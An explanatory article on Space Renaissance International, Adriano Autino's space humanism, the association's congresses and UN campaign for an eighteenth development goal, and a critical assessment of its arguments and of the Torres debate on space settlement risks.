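# Space Renaissance International and Adriano Autino's space humanism

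## What is Space Renaissance International, and what does it campaign for?

Space Renaissance International (SRI) is a small volunteer association based in northern Italy that promotes the expansion of human civilisation beyond Earth. It wants governments, space agencies and companies to begin work before 2030 on making space a place where ordinary people can travel, work and live.

SRI's outlook is largely that of Adriano Autino, an Italian software and systems engineer who was one of its founders. He calls it space humanism, or astronautic humanism, the view that human welfare, freedom and population growth require civilisation to expand into space. SRI's writers describe humanity today as living in a closed world, meaning a civilisation confined to Earth's resources and territory. They hope for an open world, in which people would live throughout the Solar System and draw on its resources.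 The association refers its members to a founding text, the *Philosophical Manifesto of the Space Renaissance*, for its principles.

Nearly everything published about SRI comes from SRI or its partners. United Nations documents are the main outside check on these accounts, but SRI supplied part of that material.

### Founding and leadership

Autino was born in 1949 in Moncrivello, a village in Piedmont. SRI dates its movement to 2008, two years before it became a legal entity. At the 2009 International Astronautical Congress, the space profession's main yearly gathering, Autino, Collins and colleagues (2009) presented a paper, *Space Renaissance*, with a plan to industrialise the region of the Earth, the Moon and the Lagrange points (places where a spacecraft can keep its position relative to both bodies with little fuel). Autino gave his affiliation as Technologies of the Frontier and Andromeda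 s.r.l., an Italian limited company. His co-authors included people from NASA's Goddard centre, the Italian aerospace research centre CIRA and the Moon Society, an American advocacy group.

The association began at a two-hour meeting in Turin on 2 August 2010. The act of incorporation, which the United Nations' *Request for observer status* (2024) reproduces along with SRI's statute, lists five people: Autino; Alberto Cavallo, of Turin; Patrick Collins, an Englishman living in Tokyo; Sergio Lebid, a Venezuelan-born American; and Julio Gonzales Saenz, a Guatemalan-born resident of Düsseldorf. They appointed themselves as the first board, with Autino as president and Cavallo as vice-president.

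In 2021 the members elected Bernard Foing president. Foing had spent about thirty years at the European Space Agency (ESA), and DLD's *Bernard Foing*, a speaker profile from a Munich technology conference, lists ESA chief scientist among his positions. Autino stayed on as chief executive. The statute lets the president appoint a chief executive with the same powers as the president, especially over money and tax. Autino and Foing both signed the association's letter to the United Nations in March 2024.

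Autino and Foing do not always agree. In October 2023 they issued a newsletter under two titles because they agreed on the text but not on the title. Autino (2023) explained that his title distanced SRI ideologically from the leaders who had brought the world to its present state. Foing's title implied that "we", the voters, shared the blame. Foing doubted that space humanists in government would do any better, and Autino replied that they would certainly do better than warmongers.

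### How the association works

SRI is a non-profit body under Italian law, with its registered office in Fino Mornasco, near Como. Its highest authority is the assembly of members, which must meet at least once a year. Every five years the assembly meets as the World Congress, which sets the association's general direction and elects the president and the board in separate votes. The board has between five and nineteen directors, all unpaid, who serve until the next congress and may stand again. Each member has one vote and may carry proxies for up to three others. The association may hire staff, but the number of paid workers may not exceed half the number of volunteers or, on the alternative measure, five per cent of the number of members.

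The drafting is a little rough. In the English translation, Article 14 allows a simple majority to amend the statute if two thirds of the members attend, while Article 16 asks for three quarters of those present and a lower attendance. (The Italian text is the binding one.)

In its March 2024 letter, SRI counted 140 registered members "in all continents", but none of the twenty countries it listed was in Africa. Its reach is wider than its membership suggests, since it runs an online academy with two webinars a month, lectures at the International Space University in Strasbourg and held an art and science festival at a Berlin observatory in 2022. It also belongs to the International Astronautical Federation (IAF), the umbrella body for agencies, companies and learned societies that runs the yearly congress. IAF's *Space Renaissance International (SRI)* dates that membership to 2022 and names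 eight SRI representatives on the federation's committees. Six of them sit on the committee for the cultural uses of space, which fits an association that describes itself as philosophical and addresses "the society at large".

### The World Congresses, 2011 to 2026

SRI has held four World Congresses. Little is on record about the first two, in 2011 and 2016, beyond their dates. In its invitation to the third, Space Renaissance International (2021) adds only that each had taught the organisers lessons and improved their methods. In the format settled by 2021, members debate two long position papers, which SRI calls theses, and hear papers from outside contributors. A final resolution then condenses the discussion into goals, programmes and recommendations. The organisers expected the approved texts to serve as the association's "Bible" for the next five years.

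The 2021 congress was titled "The Civilian Space Development". Preparatory webinars began in October 2020, five days of sessions followed, and members voted on 30 June 2021 and online over the next fifteen days. According to Space Renaissance International's *The 2021 Space Renaissance Congress Final Event July 15th, a Great Event!* (2021), 300 people from 43 countries registered. However, the list of countries includes Germany, Iran, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Ukraine twice each, with different spellings or languages for all but Iran, and it counts Hawaii and the "Republic of New Afrika" as countries. Removing the duplicates and these two entries leaves 36 countries, which is still a wide spread for such a small organization.

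Far fewer people voted. The final resolution passed with 97.83 per cent in favour and the rest abstaining, on a turnout of 65.71 per cent, and each of the two theses got 93.48 per cent. Foing was elected president with 95.35 per cent on a turnout of 61.43 per cent. Nobody voted against anything, and the newsletter mentions no rival candidate. The percentages exactly match an electorate of 70, with 46 people voting on the texts and 43 on the president, although a multiple of 70, such as 140, would also fit. When SRI's leaders speak of a mandate from their congress, they are probably referring to the votes of a few dozen committed members.

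The resolution those members approved calls mainly for a quick transition from a "space exploration" to a "space settlement" paradigm, with more money and effort for the science that settlement needs. The Lifeboat Foundation, an American non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, posted excerpts from it; the foundation's blog carries many of SRI's announcements. SRI's own account of the congress has a longer and more varied list of ideas: moving industry into space to relieve Earth's energy problem, recovering and reusing space debris, bringing art into space, and adding social inclusivity to the Kardashev scale, which originally ranked civilisations by the energy they command.

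The fourth congress ran from 30 June to 4 July 2026 on Zoom and YouTube, under the theme "Quality of Life, on Earth and Beyond", as SpacePolicyOnline's *Space Renaissance Intl IV World Congress* announced. There were at least sixteen preparatory webinars. Lifeboat Foundation's *Artemis II kisses the Moon!* advertised the sixteenth, about artists who have sent work to the International Space Station or created it on suborbital and zero-gravity flights. The congress programme included a session for people under 35 for the first time.

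Under the statute, this congress should also have chosen a president and board for the next five years. Foing was still president in January 2026, but neither news coverage nor the blogs that usually repeat SRI's announcements give an election result or the text of a final resolution. It is hard to tell from sources other than SRI's own website who now leads the association or what programme replaced the 2021 one.

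### What "civilian" means

SRI campaigns for civilian space development, which means making it possible for ordinary people, and not only trained crews, to travel, work and live in space, for long periods or permanently. The term confused even sympathetic readers when it appeared in the title of the 2021 congress, because NASA and the companies that launch commercial satellites are already civilian. After a friend raised this point, Autino (2021) conceded in *What do we mean by “Civilian Space Development”?* that SRI had explained itself badly. He uses "civilian" to mean not only non-military but also open to people who aren't professional astronauts.

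Exploration here means sending a few selected people or machines to look and come back. SRI had been trying to shift attention away from that model for some time. *Building in Space* (Autino, Ferretti and colleagues, 2018) describes a discussion forum on the change from exploration to "civil expansion", which SRI's Italian chapter organised with contributors from agencies, industry and universities. By 2022 Autino was stating the goal more boldly, saying that everyone on Earth who wishes to emigrate into space should be able to do so safely and as soon as possible.

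The distinction matters because it changes which technical problems come first. An agency that sends fit volunteers into orbit for six months can live with high fares, some radiation and some loss of bone. A family that means to stay cannot. In their letter to the United Nations, Autino and Foing took five research priorities from the 2021 resolution:

- cheap, safe and comfortable vehicles, which SRI elsewhere specifies as fully reusable;
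- protection against radiation from the Sun and from deep space;
- simulated gravity in space habitats;
- recovery of orbital debris and its reuse as material for industry;
- production of fuel in space from the resources of the Moon and near-Earth asteroids.

SRI's profile at the astronautical federation has nearly the same list, with "green environment in space habitats" in place of debris.

A space habitat would have to be very large to simulate Earth's gravity comfortably. Muscle and bone waste away in weightlessness, and the standard proposed remedy is to spin the habitat so that the floor at the rim presses against people's feet. The acceleration they feel is ω²r, where ω is the rate of rotation in radians per second and r is the distance from the axis. Fast rotation makes people dizzy. At a gentle two turns a minute, full Earth gravity requires a radius of about 224 metres, which makes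 the wheel about four times as wide as the International Space Station is long. A smaller wheel would be enough for partial gravity, but nobody knows how much gravity a human body needs over a lifetime. SRI contributes through advocacy and a "Medici Fund" for prizes and bursaries to students and young researchers, and does not build habitats itself.

### Money from armies

Before the 2026 congress, SRI proposed funding these plans by diverting military spending to civilian space development, which it argued would directly raise the quality of human life. It made the proposal in an open letter to young people, Lifeboat Foundation's *A Message to The Youth*. The letter also criticised space agencies for justifying their work by practical applications, diplomacy and national prestige while avoiding what it called the "humanization of space", and schools and universities for not teaching it.

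Space Renaissance International had raised this idea before 2026. In a text for the June 2024 session of the United Nations space committee, it called for space to be a weapons-free zone and for settlements beyond Earth "instead of wasting energy to wage wars". It said growth should be "vertical" rather than a "horizontal" contest between states for territory. The moral appeal is clear enough, but the budget proposal is thin, since the letter to the young contains no sum, no country that might go first, and no reason why a government that feels threatened by its neighbours should agree.

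### The eighteenth goal and the seat in Vienna

SRI's most definite proposal is to add an eighteenth goal, on space development, to the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs). UN member states adopted the existing seventeen, which range from ending poverty to protecting the oceans, in 2015 and hope to reach them by 2030. Foing traces the idea of an eighteenth goal to the action plan of the 2021 congress. In September 2022 SRI and a partner, ACES Worldwide, held a session alongside the General Assembly in New York, and by May 2023 Autino was describing a recently launched worldwide campaign with the slogan "Space for All, on Earth and Beyond".

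The natural place to raise the matter was the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), a body of about a hundred states that meets in Vienna and reports on space questions to the General Assembly. SRI had no standing there in 2023, so it relied on its ally the National Space Society, a much larger American group. On 5 June 2023 Karlton Johnson, who chaired the Society's board of governors, addressed the committee on behalf of the Society, SRI and, by Autino's count, thirty other organisations. The Society called the new goal "Universal and Sustainable Space Development". A panel followed in New York that September. Autino had billed it as taking place at the General Assembly, but it was held at 777 UN Plaza, an office building across the street from the United Nations. The coalition grew to more than 70 organisations by March 2024 and 82 by July.

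Autino and Foing gave five reasons for an eighteenth goal in their March 2024 letter:

1. Eight billion people need a new horizon of development, and expansion into space is the only way to make the other seventeen goals truly sustainable.
2. The goals date from 2015, when reusable rockets were still experimental. A space industry has since grown up that bears on the goals for energy, work and industry.
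3. The governments of the major powers now pursue space development as an aim of their own.
4. The existing goals cover life on land and life in water, but not life in space.
5. Space law needs updating, and so does COPUOS itself, which "needs a serious revamping". (The letter was an application to join COPUOS as an observer.)

The case for an eighteenth goal rests mostly on the first argument. The others show at most that the 2015 agenda left space out, and the General Assembly has since addressed that in its own way with its "Space2030" Agenda. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2024) describes that agenda as using satellites, space data and other space technology to reach the existing goals on Earth. Autino praises what space technology has done for the seventeen goals but denies that it will be enough while humanity stays within the limits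 of one planet. Whether a separate goal is needed therefore depends on whether one accepts the argument for expansion. An official who rejects it has no obvious reason to want an eighteenth goal when the Space2030 Agenda already exists.

SRI's application for observer status at COPUOS went better than its campaign. Since 2010, COPUOS has granted non-governmental organisations provisional observer status for three years, with a possible fourth, while they apply for consultative status with the United Nations Economic and Social Council. If the Council agrees, the observer status becomes permanent. In June 2024 the committee granted SRI provisional status on these terms. It used the same wording for the four other applicants: the African Astronomical Society, the Global Satellite Operators Association, the Outer Space Institute and the Space Data Association. The committee thereby confirmed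 that SRI is a real organisation with relevant aims, but took no position on whether humanity should settle the Solar System. Observers can attend and speak but have no part in the committee's decisions.

SRI overstated its progress toward an 18th Sustainable Development Goal (SDG). Schreiber (2024), in *Space Renaissance International Achieves Observer Status At U.N. COPUOS*, relayed the association's announcement, which refers to its "significant progress in the ratification of an 18th SDG". The goals are part of a General Assembly resolution, which is not subject to ratification, and only the member states could add to them. The support the announcement describes came from "several delegates, in informal talks".

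The provisional status runs until June 2027, or 2028 with the extra year. In March 2024 Autino and Foing wrote that SRI had begun working towards consultative status with the Economic and Social Council, but there is no public sign that the Council has granted it. Four people represented SRI at the committee's June 2026 session, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Space Renaissance International at COPUOS 69*. Werner Grandl spoke about the urgency of starting experiments with simulated gravity and about the legacy of Gerard O'Neill, the American physicist who designed large rotating habitats in the 1970s. Gülin Dede argued for an eighteenth goal.

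There is no sign that COPUOS, the General Assembly or any other United Nations body has acted on it. At the same session, the *EU Statement at COPUOS69 on Space2030 Agenda* (2026), delivered on behalf of the European Union's member states and four other countries, welcomed the contribution of space to "all 17" development goals.

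## Why does space humanism say that civilisation must leave Earth?

SRI's campaigns rest on an argument that Autino had worked out years before the association existed. Autino (2002), in *The Copernican Evidence*, a paper for that year's International Astronautical Congress, called for a "Space Age Philosophy" and sketched his own version of one. He made the moral case again at the 2015 congress, and SRI has a manifesto along similar lines. Autino does not number his steps, but together these texts give the following argument:

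1. People are civilisation's greatest wealth, and each of them has a right to work, to prosper and to have children.
2. Those rights require growth.
3. Growth in a closed world ends in scarcity, authoritarian rule and decline.
4. Space offers almost unlimited energy and materials.
5. The chance to reach them may not last. In 2002 Autino gave it "maybe 50 years".

He concludes that expansion into space is a moral duty.

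### Forerunners and founding texts

The 2002 paper opens with a dialogue by the Italian poet Giacomo Leopardi, in which the Sun refuses to keep circling the Earth and wants Copernicus to persuade humanity to move instead. Autino thought that people of his own day had an equally mistaken picture of the world, and that philosophers and teachers would have to correct it. He searched the education pages of NASA and ESA and found plenty of science but almost no philosophy. The "Copernican evidence" of his title is the sight of the Earth from orbit. He believed that this sight changes everyone who sees it, so he wanted as many people as possible to go into orbit and see it.

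Autino then did what engineers do at the start of a project and wrote a specification. Its fifteen requirements fall into five groups:

- Four concern expansion: the philosophy must aim at the "high frontier", carry people beyond their birth planet, help them settle the Solar System and use its resources, and treat the world as open.
- Four concern people and growth: it must put intelligent life first, prize intelligence and excellence, set the economy and civilisation growing again, and make use of everyone alive.
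- Three concern freedom and fairness: it must be "totally freedom oriented", extend individual rights across the Solar System, and bring education and information to the poorest cheaply or free.
- Two concern business: it must remove barriers to trade and help companies form teams strong enough to pay for opening up space.
- The last two are a gentle use of nature and a shelf life of at least five hundred years.

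This method is flawed because several of the requirements are already conclusions. A philosopher who answered Autino's call could argue for settling the Solar System but not against it.

Autino named Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, Gerard O'Neill and Krafft Ehricke as forerunners. Tsiolkovsky was a Russian schoolteacher who worked out the basic mathematics of rocket flight. Ehricke, a German-born rocket engineer, argued in the United States for an "extraterrestrial imperative" and used the phrase "open world" before Autino did, in the title of a 1981 article about industry on the Moon. Autino also drew heavily on Marco Bernasconi, a consultant who wrote about space and society. From 1998 to 2000 an email group called "Greater Earth" discussed these ideas and finally agreed on a *Manifesto of the Greater Earth*, which promised a "new humanistic vision of the world". Autino and Bernasconi wrote it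 with Michael Martin-Smith, D. Christlein and A. Woods. Bernasconi (2006), in *Astronautics*, later provided the most detailed set of numbers for the philosophy, which he called "Astronautical Humanism".

The date of SRI's own manifesto is less certain. The statute that SRI sent to COPUOS links to a copy in a web folder for July 2012, but the text is probably older. One article of the statute attributes the manifesto to the Space Renaissance Initiative, a network that predates the association. A critical essay in the American socialist magazine Monthly Review quotes at length from a manifesto that the Initiative had online by April 2010, under the title "Help the Space Economy Revolution!". This is probably the same document or an earlier version.

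In that text the Initiative treated the fall of the Berlin Wall as the crisis of collectivism and the financial crash of 2008 as the crisis of neoliberalism, and blamed both on a "closed-world, terro-centric philosophy". This diagnosis is weak because the Soviet and Western economies were both confined to Earth, so confinement cannot explain why one system collapsed in 1989 and the other carried on. The crash of 2008 began with bad mortgage debt, and a shortage of raw materials was at most a minor cause. SRI still recommended the manifesto in the 2026 open letter to young people on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog.

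### People as wealth, and the need for growth

Autino's argument starts from the value he places on people. In 2002 he called the "nearly 7 billion human beings" then alive (the real figure was about 6.3 billion) the greatest wealth humanity had ever had, and wondered how many Einsteins were starving in shanty towns. He wanted everyone to have room to work, to be rich, happy and free, and to bring up children.

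Much of this is easy to accept, but it supports less than Autino needs. The possibility that an Einstein goes undiscovered is a reason to feed and teach the people who already exist, but it has no bearing on whether there should be more of them. A right to have children doesn't require a growing population either, because everyone can exercise it while the population stays level. The right to be rich gives him more support, because billions of people are poor and cannot become rich without more energy, housing and transport than they have now.

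Population growth is likely to end by itself. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would rise from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then fall slightly. In more than half of all countries, women already have fewer than 2.1 children on average, roughly the number that keeps a population stable. Families have become smaller mainly because more children survive, more girls go to school and more people can get contraception.

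Autino thought a population that stopped growing would be a catastrophe. People who hoped for one, he wrote, would find that they had voted "for the end of our kind", because a species starts to die out once it has filled its ecological niche. In fact, many species have lasted for millions of years without steadily increasing. A shrinking population does cause real problems, such as fewer workers for each pensioner and perhaps fewer new ideas. But it is hard to see how metal from asteroids would help, since a shortage of metal isn't why South Koreans average less than one child per woman.

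The case for growth therefore depends more on prosperity than on population. The evidence is mixed on whether prosperity can grow without using more resources. Britain has roughly halved greenhouse gas emissions within its borders since 1990, while its economy has grown by more than two thirds. People in the European Union use less than half as much energy as Americans and live longer. Yet global extraction of raw materials has more than tripled since 1970. Welfare can grow faster than resource use, but nobody has yet shown that the whole world can become rich while using less.

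Bernasconi estimated that ten billion people would need 70 to 140 terawatts of heat or its equivalent, while the world uses about 20 terawatts today. That is 7 to 14 kilowatts per person, and Americans use about nine. He therefore assumes that everyone will live roughly as Americans do, with little gain in efficiency.

Bernasconi also tried to show that sharing cannot replace growth. In his example, a fifth of the world's people use three quarters of its energy. If everyone had an equal share of the same total, each person would get about 27 per cent of what the rich fifth use now, and population growth would reduce that to 16 per cent. The arithmetic is right, but he leaves out the gains for the poorer four fifths. Their energy use per person would more than triple at first, and would still be nearly twice its original level after the population had grown. The calculation does show why rich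 voters would resist sharing, but it assumes that total production stays fixed, which few advocates of sharing propose.

### Life in a closed world

In the 2002 paper, the closed world declines fast. Growing numbers of people compete for what Autino calls a "finite loot". Then the population falls, technology is lost, authoritarian "solutions" spread, and disease destroys the species or at least its civilisation. SRI's later versions are similar. Space Renaissance International's *expanding humanity into space event*, a call for student teams, summarises the manifesto's closed-world scenario as a spiral of shortages, global warming and political crisis, in which the "true nightmare" is the loss of hope. Space Renaissance International's (2024) letter to the United Nations quotes the 2021 congress resolution, which offered a choice between a Solar System civilisation and a return to "a stone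 age".

In *A greater world is possible!*, Autino (2015) wrote that "Stephen Hawking and other philosophers" had warned that the Earth would be able to sustain only one billion people within this century. He concluded that expansion was needed to prevent a "giant holocaust of six billion people and more". The figure had circulated since at least March 2009. In a press release, National Space Society's *Space Renaissance Press Conference In London On March 31* (2009), the Initiative warned of an implosion to one billion by the end of the century and named no source. In their congress paper that October, Autino and colleagues credited the figure to "Professor Lovelock", meaning James Lovelock, the British scientist known for the Gaia hypothesis.

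Lovelock is the likelier source. He predicted around that time that perhaps a billion people or fewer would survive the century, but he blamed climate change, whereas SRI's writers blamed shortages of energy and raw materials. In 2012 he said that he had been alarmist about the climate. Hawking urged people to settle other planets, but his best-known warnings were about disasters such as nuclear war and engineered viruses. The claim also became stronger between 2009 and 2015, changing from a guess about how many people might survive a collapse to a limit on how many the Earth can support. The Earth now feeds more than eight billion people, though unequally, which gives little support to such a limit.

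Bernasconi comes closer to a test by citing a 1992 study by Yamagiwa and Nagatomo, who used World2, a computer model of the world economy that the American engineer Jay Forrester had published in 1971. In Forrester's standard runs, several billion people die within a generation. In the 1992 runs, putting 1 per cent of the rate of resource use into solar power satellites prevented the collapse, even when the satellites were built on the ground. The result is encouraging for space humanists, but much of it follows from the model's design. Forrester gave his simulated world a fixed stock of natural resources, so almost any large new supply would have postponed the crash.

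The economist Julian Simon agreed with Autino that people are the greatest resource, but drew the opposite conclusion. Simon argued that people respond to scarcity by inventing substitutes, and so produce slightly more than they use up. Bernasconi replied that Simon was extrapolating from price trends without asking what had caused them, and that past communities had grown in an open world, with new land to move into. His warning against treating a trend as a law is fair, but Simon could point to a long record of falling prices and rising harvests, while the predicted collapse has not yet happened.

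Japan is a difficult case for Autino's argument about authoritarian rule, because it is still a rich democracy even though it imports most of its fuel and its population has been falling for more than a decade. He could reply that Japan trades with a world that is still growing, which is true, and that nobody has yet seen growth stop worldwide.

### How much would space add?

According to the statute, space has an "infinite supply of resources". Sunlight, at least, is plentiful there, and a panel in a high orbit gets it almost round the clock. Bernasconi's main example is the Lunar Power System, the physicist David Criswell's design for solar plants on the Moon. Some forty years after serious work began, the plants would beam 20 terawatts of electricity to receivers on Earth. Bernasconi put the cost at $18 trillion in 1997 dollars. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the system would earn more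 than $15 trillion a year, and it would still return about 12 per cent if it cost ten times as much. That electricity price is now the weak point, because new solar farms on Earth sell power for about half as much, although they need storage for the night.

The Earth also has plenty of sunlight. Bernasconi estimated that ten billion people could manage with 25 to 35 terawatts if they ran nearly everything on electricity. A solar farm in a sunny place yields about ten watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so supplying that much power would take around 3 million square kilometres of solar farms, or 2 per cent of the world's land. His receivers for power from space would need perhaps a tenth of that area, which is an advantage but does not make space power necessary.

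Materials are harder to bring in from space. In 1972, Ehricke estimated that a lunar industry delivering a million tonnes a year would cost $510 billion over thirty years. The world makes almost two thousand times that weight of steel a year. Bernasconi himself called the flow modest, and he expected the Moon to supply far less copper, zinc and lead than the market needs. He saw no need for food from space in this century.

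A larger supply also runs out if growth continues. At 2 per cent growth a year, use multiplies by a factor F in ln F ÷ ln 1.02 years. If space offered a thousand times what humanity uses now, rising demand would take up all of it in about 350 years. A million times current use would last about 700 years, because each further factor of a thousand adds only 350. The Sun's entire output is roughly twenty trillion times present human energy use, and it would be fully committed in about 1,500 years. In 2002 Autino was more careful than the statute, writing that space could provide enough "for several centuries". That claim is defensible, and several centuries is a long time by any political standard, but scarcity would only be postponed.

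Space humanists could use the same arithmetic to make a better argument than their usual one. If energy use grows by 2 per cent a year from today's 20 terawatts, it will reach 1,000 terawatts in about two hundred years. Nearly all of that energy ends up as heat. If it came from fuel, reactors or power stations in space, it would heat the planet by about two watts per square metre, close to the effect of the carbon dioxide that people have added so far. Anyone who insists on such growth will eventually have to move industry off the Earth, because power imported from space would still add heat here.

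### Fifty years

Autino gave no calculation for his fifty years, which would end around 2052. He reasoned that growth in a closed system would by then have turned into decline, and that a declining civilisation would never recover the strength to leave. The United Nations projects that the world's population will still be growing in 2052.

The technical obstacles have meanwhile become smaller. The Space Shuttle cost more than $50,000 per kilogram carried to orbit, while SpaceX's Falcon 9 costs roughly $3,000. Autino (2023) called 2015, the year SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster after an orbital launch, a "turning point" in history. The 2021 congress expected fully reusable vehicles such as SpaceX's Starship to bring the price of a seat to orbit below $1 million. Private passengers have been paying more than $50 million, so prices are still far above that level, but each fall makes a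 late start less expensive.

A great war or a long depression could still prevent expansion into space. A society that had to rebuild afterwards would also lack the easily mined coal and oil that powered the first industrial revolution. These risks are a reason to make progress while times are good, but they don't set a deadline. Autino (2020) made a similar point without a deadline in *My determined refutation of Phil Torres’s arguments against space colonization*. He argued that expanding into space will at least give people a choice about their future, which they won't have if they stay on Earth. This justifies keeping the option open, and research and cheaper rockets might be enough to do that for now.

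### The first Renaissance

The word "renaissance" in SRI's name reflects a theory of history. Autino wrote in 2002 that Europeans were growing in a small space and had to develop technology, while the Chinese had a large territory and plenty of rivers and went on using water machines for centuries. In his account, the pressure in Europe drove people overseas, "the planet became bigger", and the Renaissance and Luther's Reformation followed. He wrote that humanity today is where Europe was in 1400.

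The dates do not fit his account. Petrarch, the poet who led the revival of classical learning, died in 1374. Brunelleschi completed the dome of Florence cathedral in 1436, and Leonardo da Vinci was forty when Columbus sailed in 1492. Luther's Reformation did come later, in 1517. Europe was also not overcrowded in 1400, because the Black Death had killed at least a third of its people half a century earlier and the population had not recovered. Portugal, which began the Atlantic voyages, had only about a million inhabitants, and its captains sought gold, slaves and later spices.

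The comparison with China creates another problem. If confinement made Europeans inventive and space made the Chinese complacent, more room should slow invention. Yet Autino prescribes "a wider territory, plenty of 'rivers'", by which he means energy. He might say that invention is now well advanced and people need room to consolidate it, but then the European example no longer shows that room produces a renaissance.

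A later period, the Industrial Revolution, would support Autino's argument better. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz has argued that coal and the produce of American land helped Britain to grow past limits that held back the richest parts of China. This is close to the point Autino wants to make about energy and territory, although much of the American produce came from slave plantations on land taken from its inhabitants.

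The movement also has a version of the story that avoids the problem with dates. Lunarpedia's *Space Renaissance Intiative*, an entry in a wiki about the Moon, presents the old Renaissance as a model of patronage and high ambition. The manifesto credits families such as the Medici with "enlightened patronage" that led to modern science and eventually to the American and French Revolutions. But if patronage produced the Renaissance, new territory was not essential to it. The essay in Monthly Review objects that the Medici were bankers who used their money to strengthen their own position in a feudal society and put family members on the papal throne. A reply to the essay, P2P Foundation's *Humanizing the cosmos, a critique and counter-critique*, calls it astounding that the critic should build so much on this one manifesto, apparently because it contained the word "renaissance". This complaint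 from other space enthusiasts is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the objection about the Medici.

### From survival to duty

In 2015 Autino called expansion "not an option, but a moral imperative". This claim rests on a view of the purpose of morality that Bernasconi explained most fully. He adopted the science fiction writer Theodore Sturgeon's definition of ethics as the rules by which an individual lives so as to help the species. He also drew on the novelist Robert Heinlein's observation that an extinct species has no morals. Heinlein's observation is true, but it shows only that morality requires survival, not that survival is the purpose of morality. Bernasconi did set one firm limit: no king, state or United Nations may sacrifice people's lives without their consent.

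Autino also argues that expansion would make people morally better. He wrote in 2015 that technology is "the main support of morals" because industry, mass education and steady jobs had reduced fear and given people free time. This is partly convincing, but some of the most industrialised and best-educated countries started the wars of the twentieth century. By 2020 he claimed only that the resources of space would give ethics "a great chance" to improve.

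Someone can reject this philosophy and still think that preventing six billion deaths is a duty, but settling space could not prevent them through emigration. The world's population grows by about 190,000 people a day, so a ship with a hundred seats would have to leave full 1,900 times a day just to keep it level. Space settlement would have to help by supplying energy and materials. Bernasconi expected the first generation of space development to supply mainly power and a few scarce materials, and wrote that it would not otherwise relieve the pressure of overpopulation.

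## How does Autino answer those who think space settlement dangerous or unjust?

Settling space could be dangerous or unjust even if space supplied everything Autino hopes for. Some critics expect settlement to end in catastrophic war. Others think it would repeat the wrongs of colonialism, or that it gives people an excuse to neglect the Earth. These critics usually write about space settlement in general, or about Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos. The Monthly Review essay dealt with a manifesto that predates SRI, and no independent critique of SRI itself has been found.

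### Torres's case for delay

In 2018 the philosopher Phil Torres, now Émile Torres, published "Space colonization and suffering risks" in the journal *Futures*. A suffering risk is a danger of suffering on a far greater scale than any that has occurred on Earth. Torres wanted to reassess the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "maxipok rule". *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a critique of the rule, quotes it as advice to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

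Bostrom had argued that if space could hold vast numbers of happy people, every year of delay means lives that never begin. But he concluded that safety matters far more than speed, and that cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Under Maxipok, settlement is therefore justified only if it makes humanity safer. Torres thinks it could make humanity less safe, although many people assume it would help because a disaster on one planet would leave survivors on others.

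Torres wrote a shorter version of the argument for the magazine Nautilus that July. Settlers on different planets, or in large rotating habitats, would face different conditions and evolve into different species. Technology that alters bodies and brains would speed this up, and each group would develop its own languages, religions and governments. Eventually they would struggle to read one another's intentions, and some might doubt whether the others were conscious.

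Mistrust of this kind leads to what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma. One group arms itself in case its neighbour attacks. The neighbour cannot tell whether the weapons are for defence, so it arms too, which seems to confirm the first group's fears. Torres stresses that this can happen even when everyone wants peace.

On Earth, people escape the dilemma by accepting a government with a monopoly on force, which Thomas Hobbes called the Leviathan. Torres thinks distance rules this out among the stars. A signal takes about 20 years to reach the star Gliese 581. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80, and news of its arrival would take another 20 to get back. Torres expects deterrence to fail as well. A victim with many neighbours might not know which one to punish, and a weapon such as a redirected asteroid might leave nobody to retaliate.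 Each civilisation would then have a reason to strike first.

The philosopher John Danaher, who reconstructed the argument in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), thought it supports a modest conclusion better than a strong one. If no government can span the stars, settlers cannot rule out a catastrophic war. Torres goes much further and treats every second of delay as "immensely desirable", replacing maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But people who stay on Earth may also die out, so maximin favours staying only if the worst war in space would be worse than extinction. The argument therefore depends on such a war causing suffering on a huge scale, not only death.

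### Autino's reply

Autino answered in an SRI newsletter of 11 November 2020, calling Torres's paper a "nonsense theory". He was just as rude about the political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose book *Dark Skies* had inspired the paper.

Autino's reply contains some arguments as well as insults. He wrote that nobody today can know how people will think in thousands or millions of years, and compared trying to do so to a person of average intelligence imagining life with an IQ of 200. He also pointed out that Torres gives these descendants advanced weapons but not advanced ethics. That objection is fair, because anyone who predicts enormous progress in weapons and none in ethics ought to explain the difference.

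However, Autino himself predicts that the abundance of space will reduce fear and improve behaviour. If the minds of distant descendants are unknowable, he has no better grounds for this than Torres has for expecting war. This ignorance still weakens Torres's case more, because Torres needs some evidence that war is likely before advising everyone to wait as long as possible. Danaher similarly objects that a disaster should be more than barely plausible before people reorganise their plans around it.

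Autino's main argument is about human nature. He accuses Torres of assuming that humans are bad, whereas space humanists believe that people with enough resources and room will live in peace, apart from a few psychopaths, because they can get what they want without killing for it. But Hobbes gave three causes of violence: competition for scarce goods, fear for one's own safety, and the desire for a fearsome reputation. Abundance deals mainly with competition, but the security dilemma comes from fear.

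One settlement might attack another with very little malice. Suppose it sees a probability *p* that its neighbour will one day destroy it, a loss of *L*. Destroying the neighbour first would bring a loss of *C*, including guilt and the danger of retaliation. A settlement that cares only about its own expected losses will strike if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *L* is a thousand times *C*, a probability of just over one in a thousand is enough. The neighbour can reason the same way, which gives both sides more cause for suspicion. Greater wealth might make matters worse, since each side would have more to lose. Better information about the neighbour would help, as would anything that made a first strike more harmful to the attacker, such as reliable retaliation or close trade ties.

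Rich democracies have rarely if ever fought one another, which gives Autino some support. But the European powers that went to war in 1914 were among the richest societies the world had known, and they traded heavily with each other. Torres had considered the idea that democracy and trade bring peace, and replied that nobody can guarantee that space settlements will have either.

Autino also sees a fear of diversity in Torres, and calls it the seed of all racism. He finds it odd that people mourn the loss of species but cannot look forward to a great variety of cultures. This misses the point that heavily armed strangers may misread one another, however interesting their cultures are. Autino partly concedes the difficulty when he writes that new human species will extend history by millions of years, "perhaps perpetuating good and bad behaviors".

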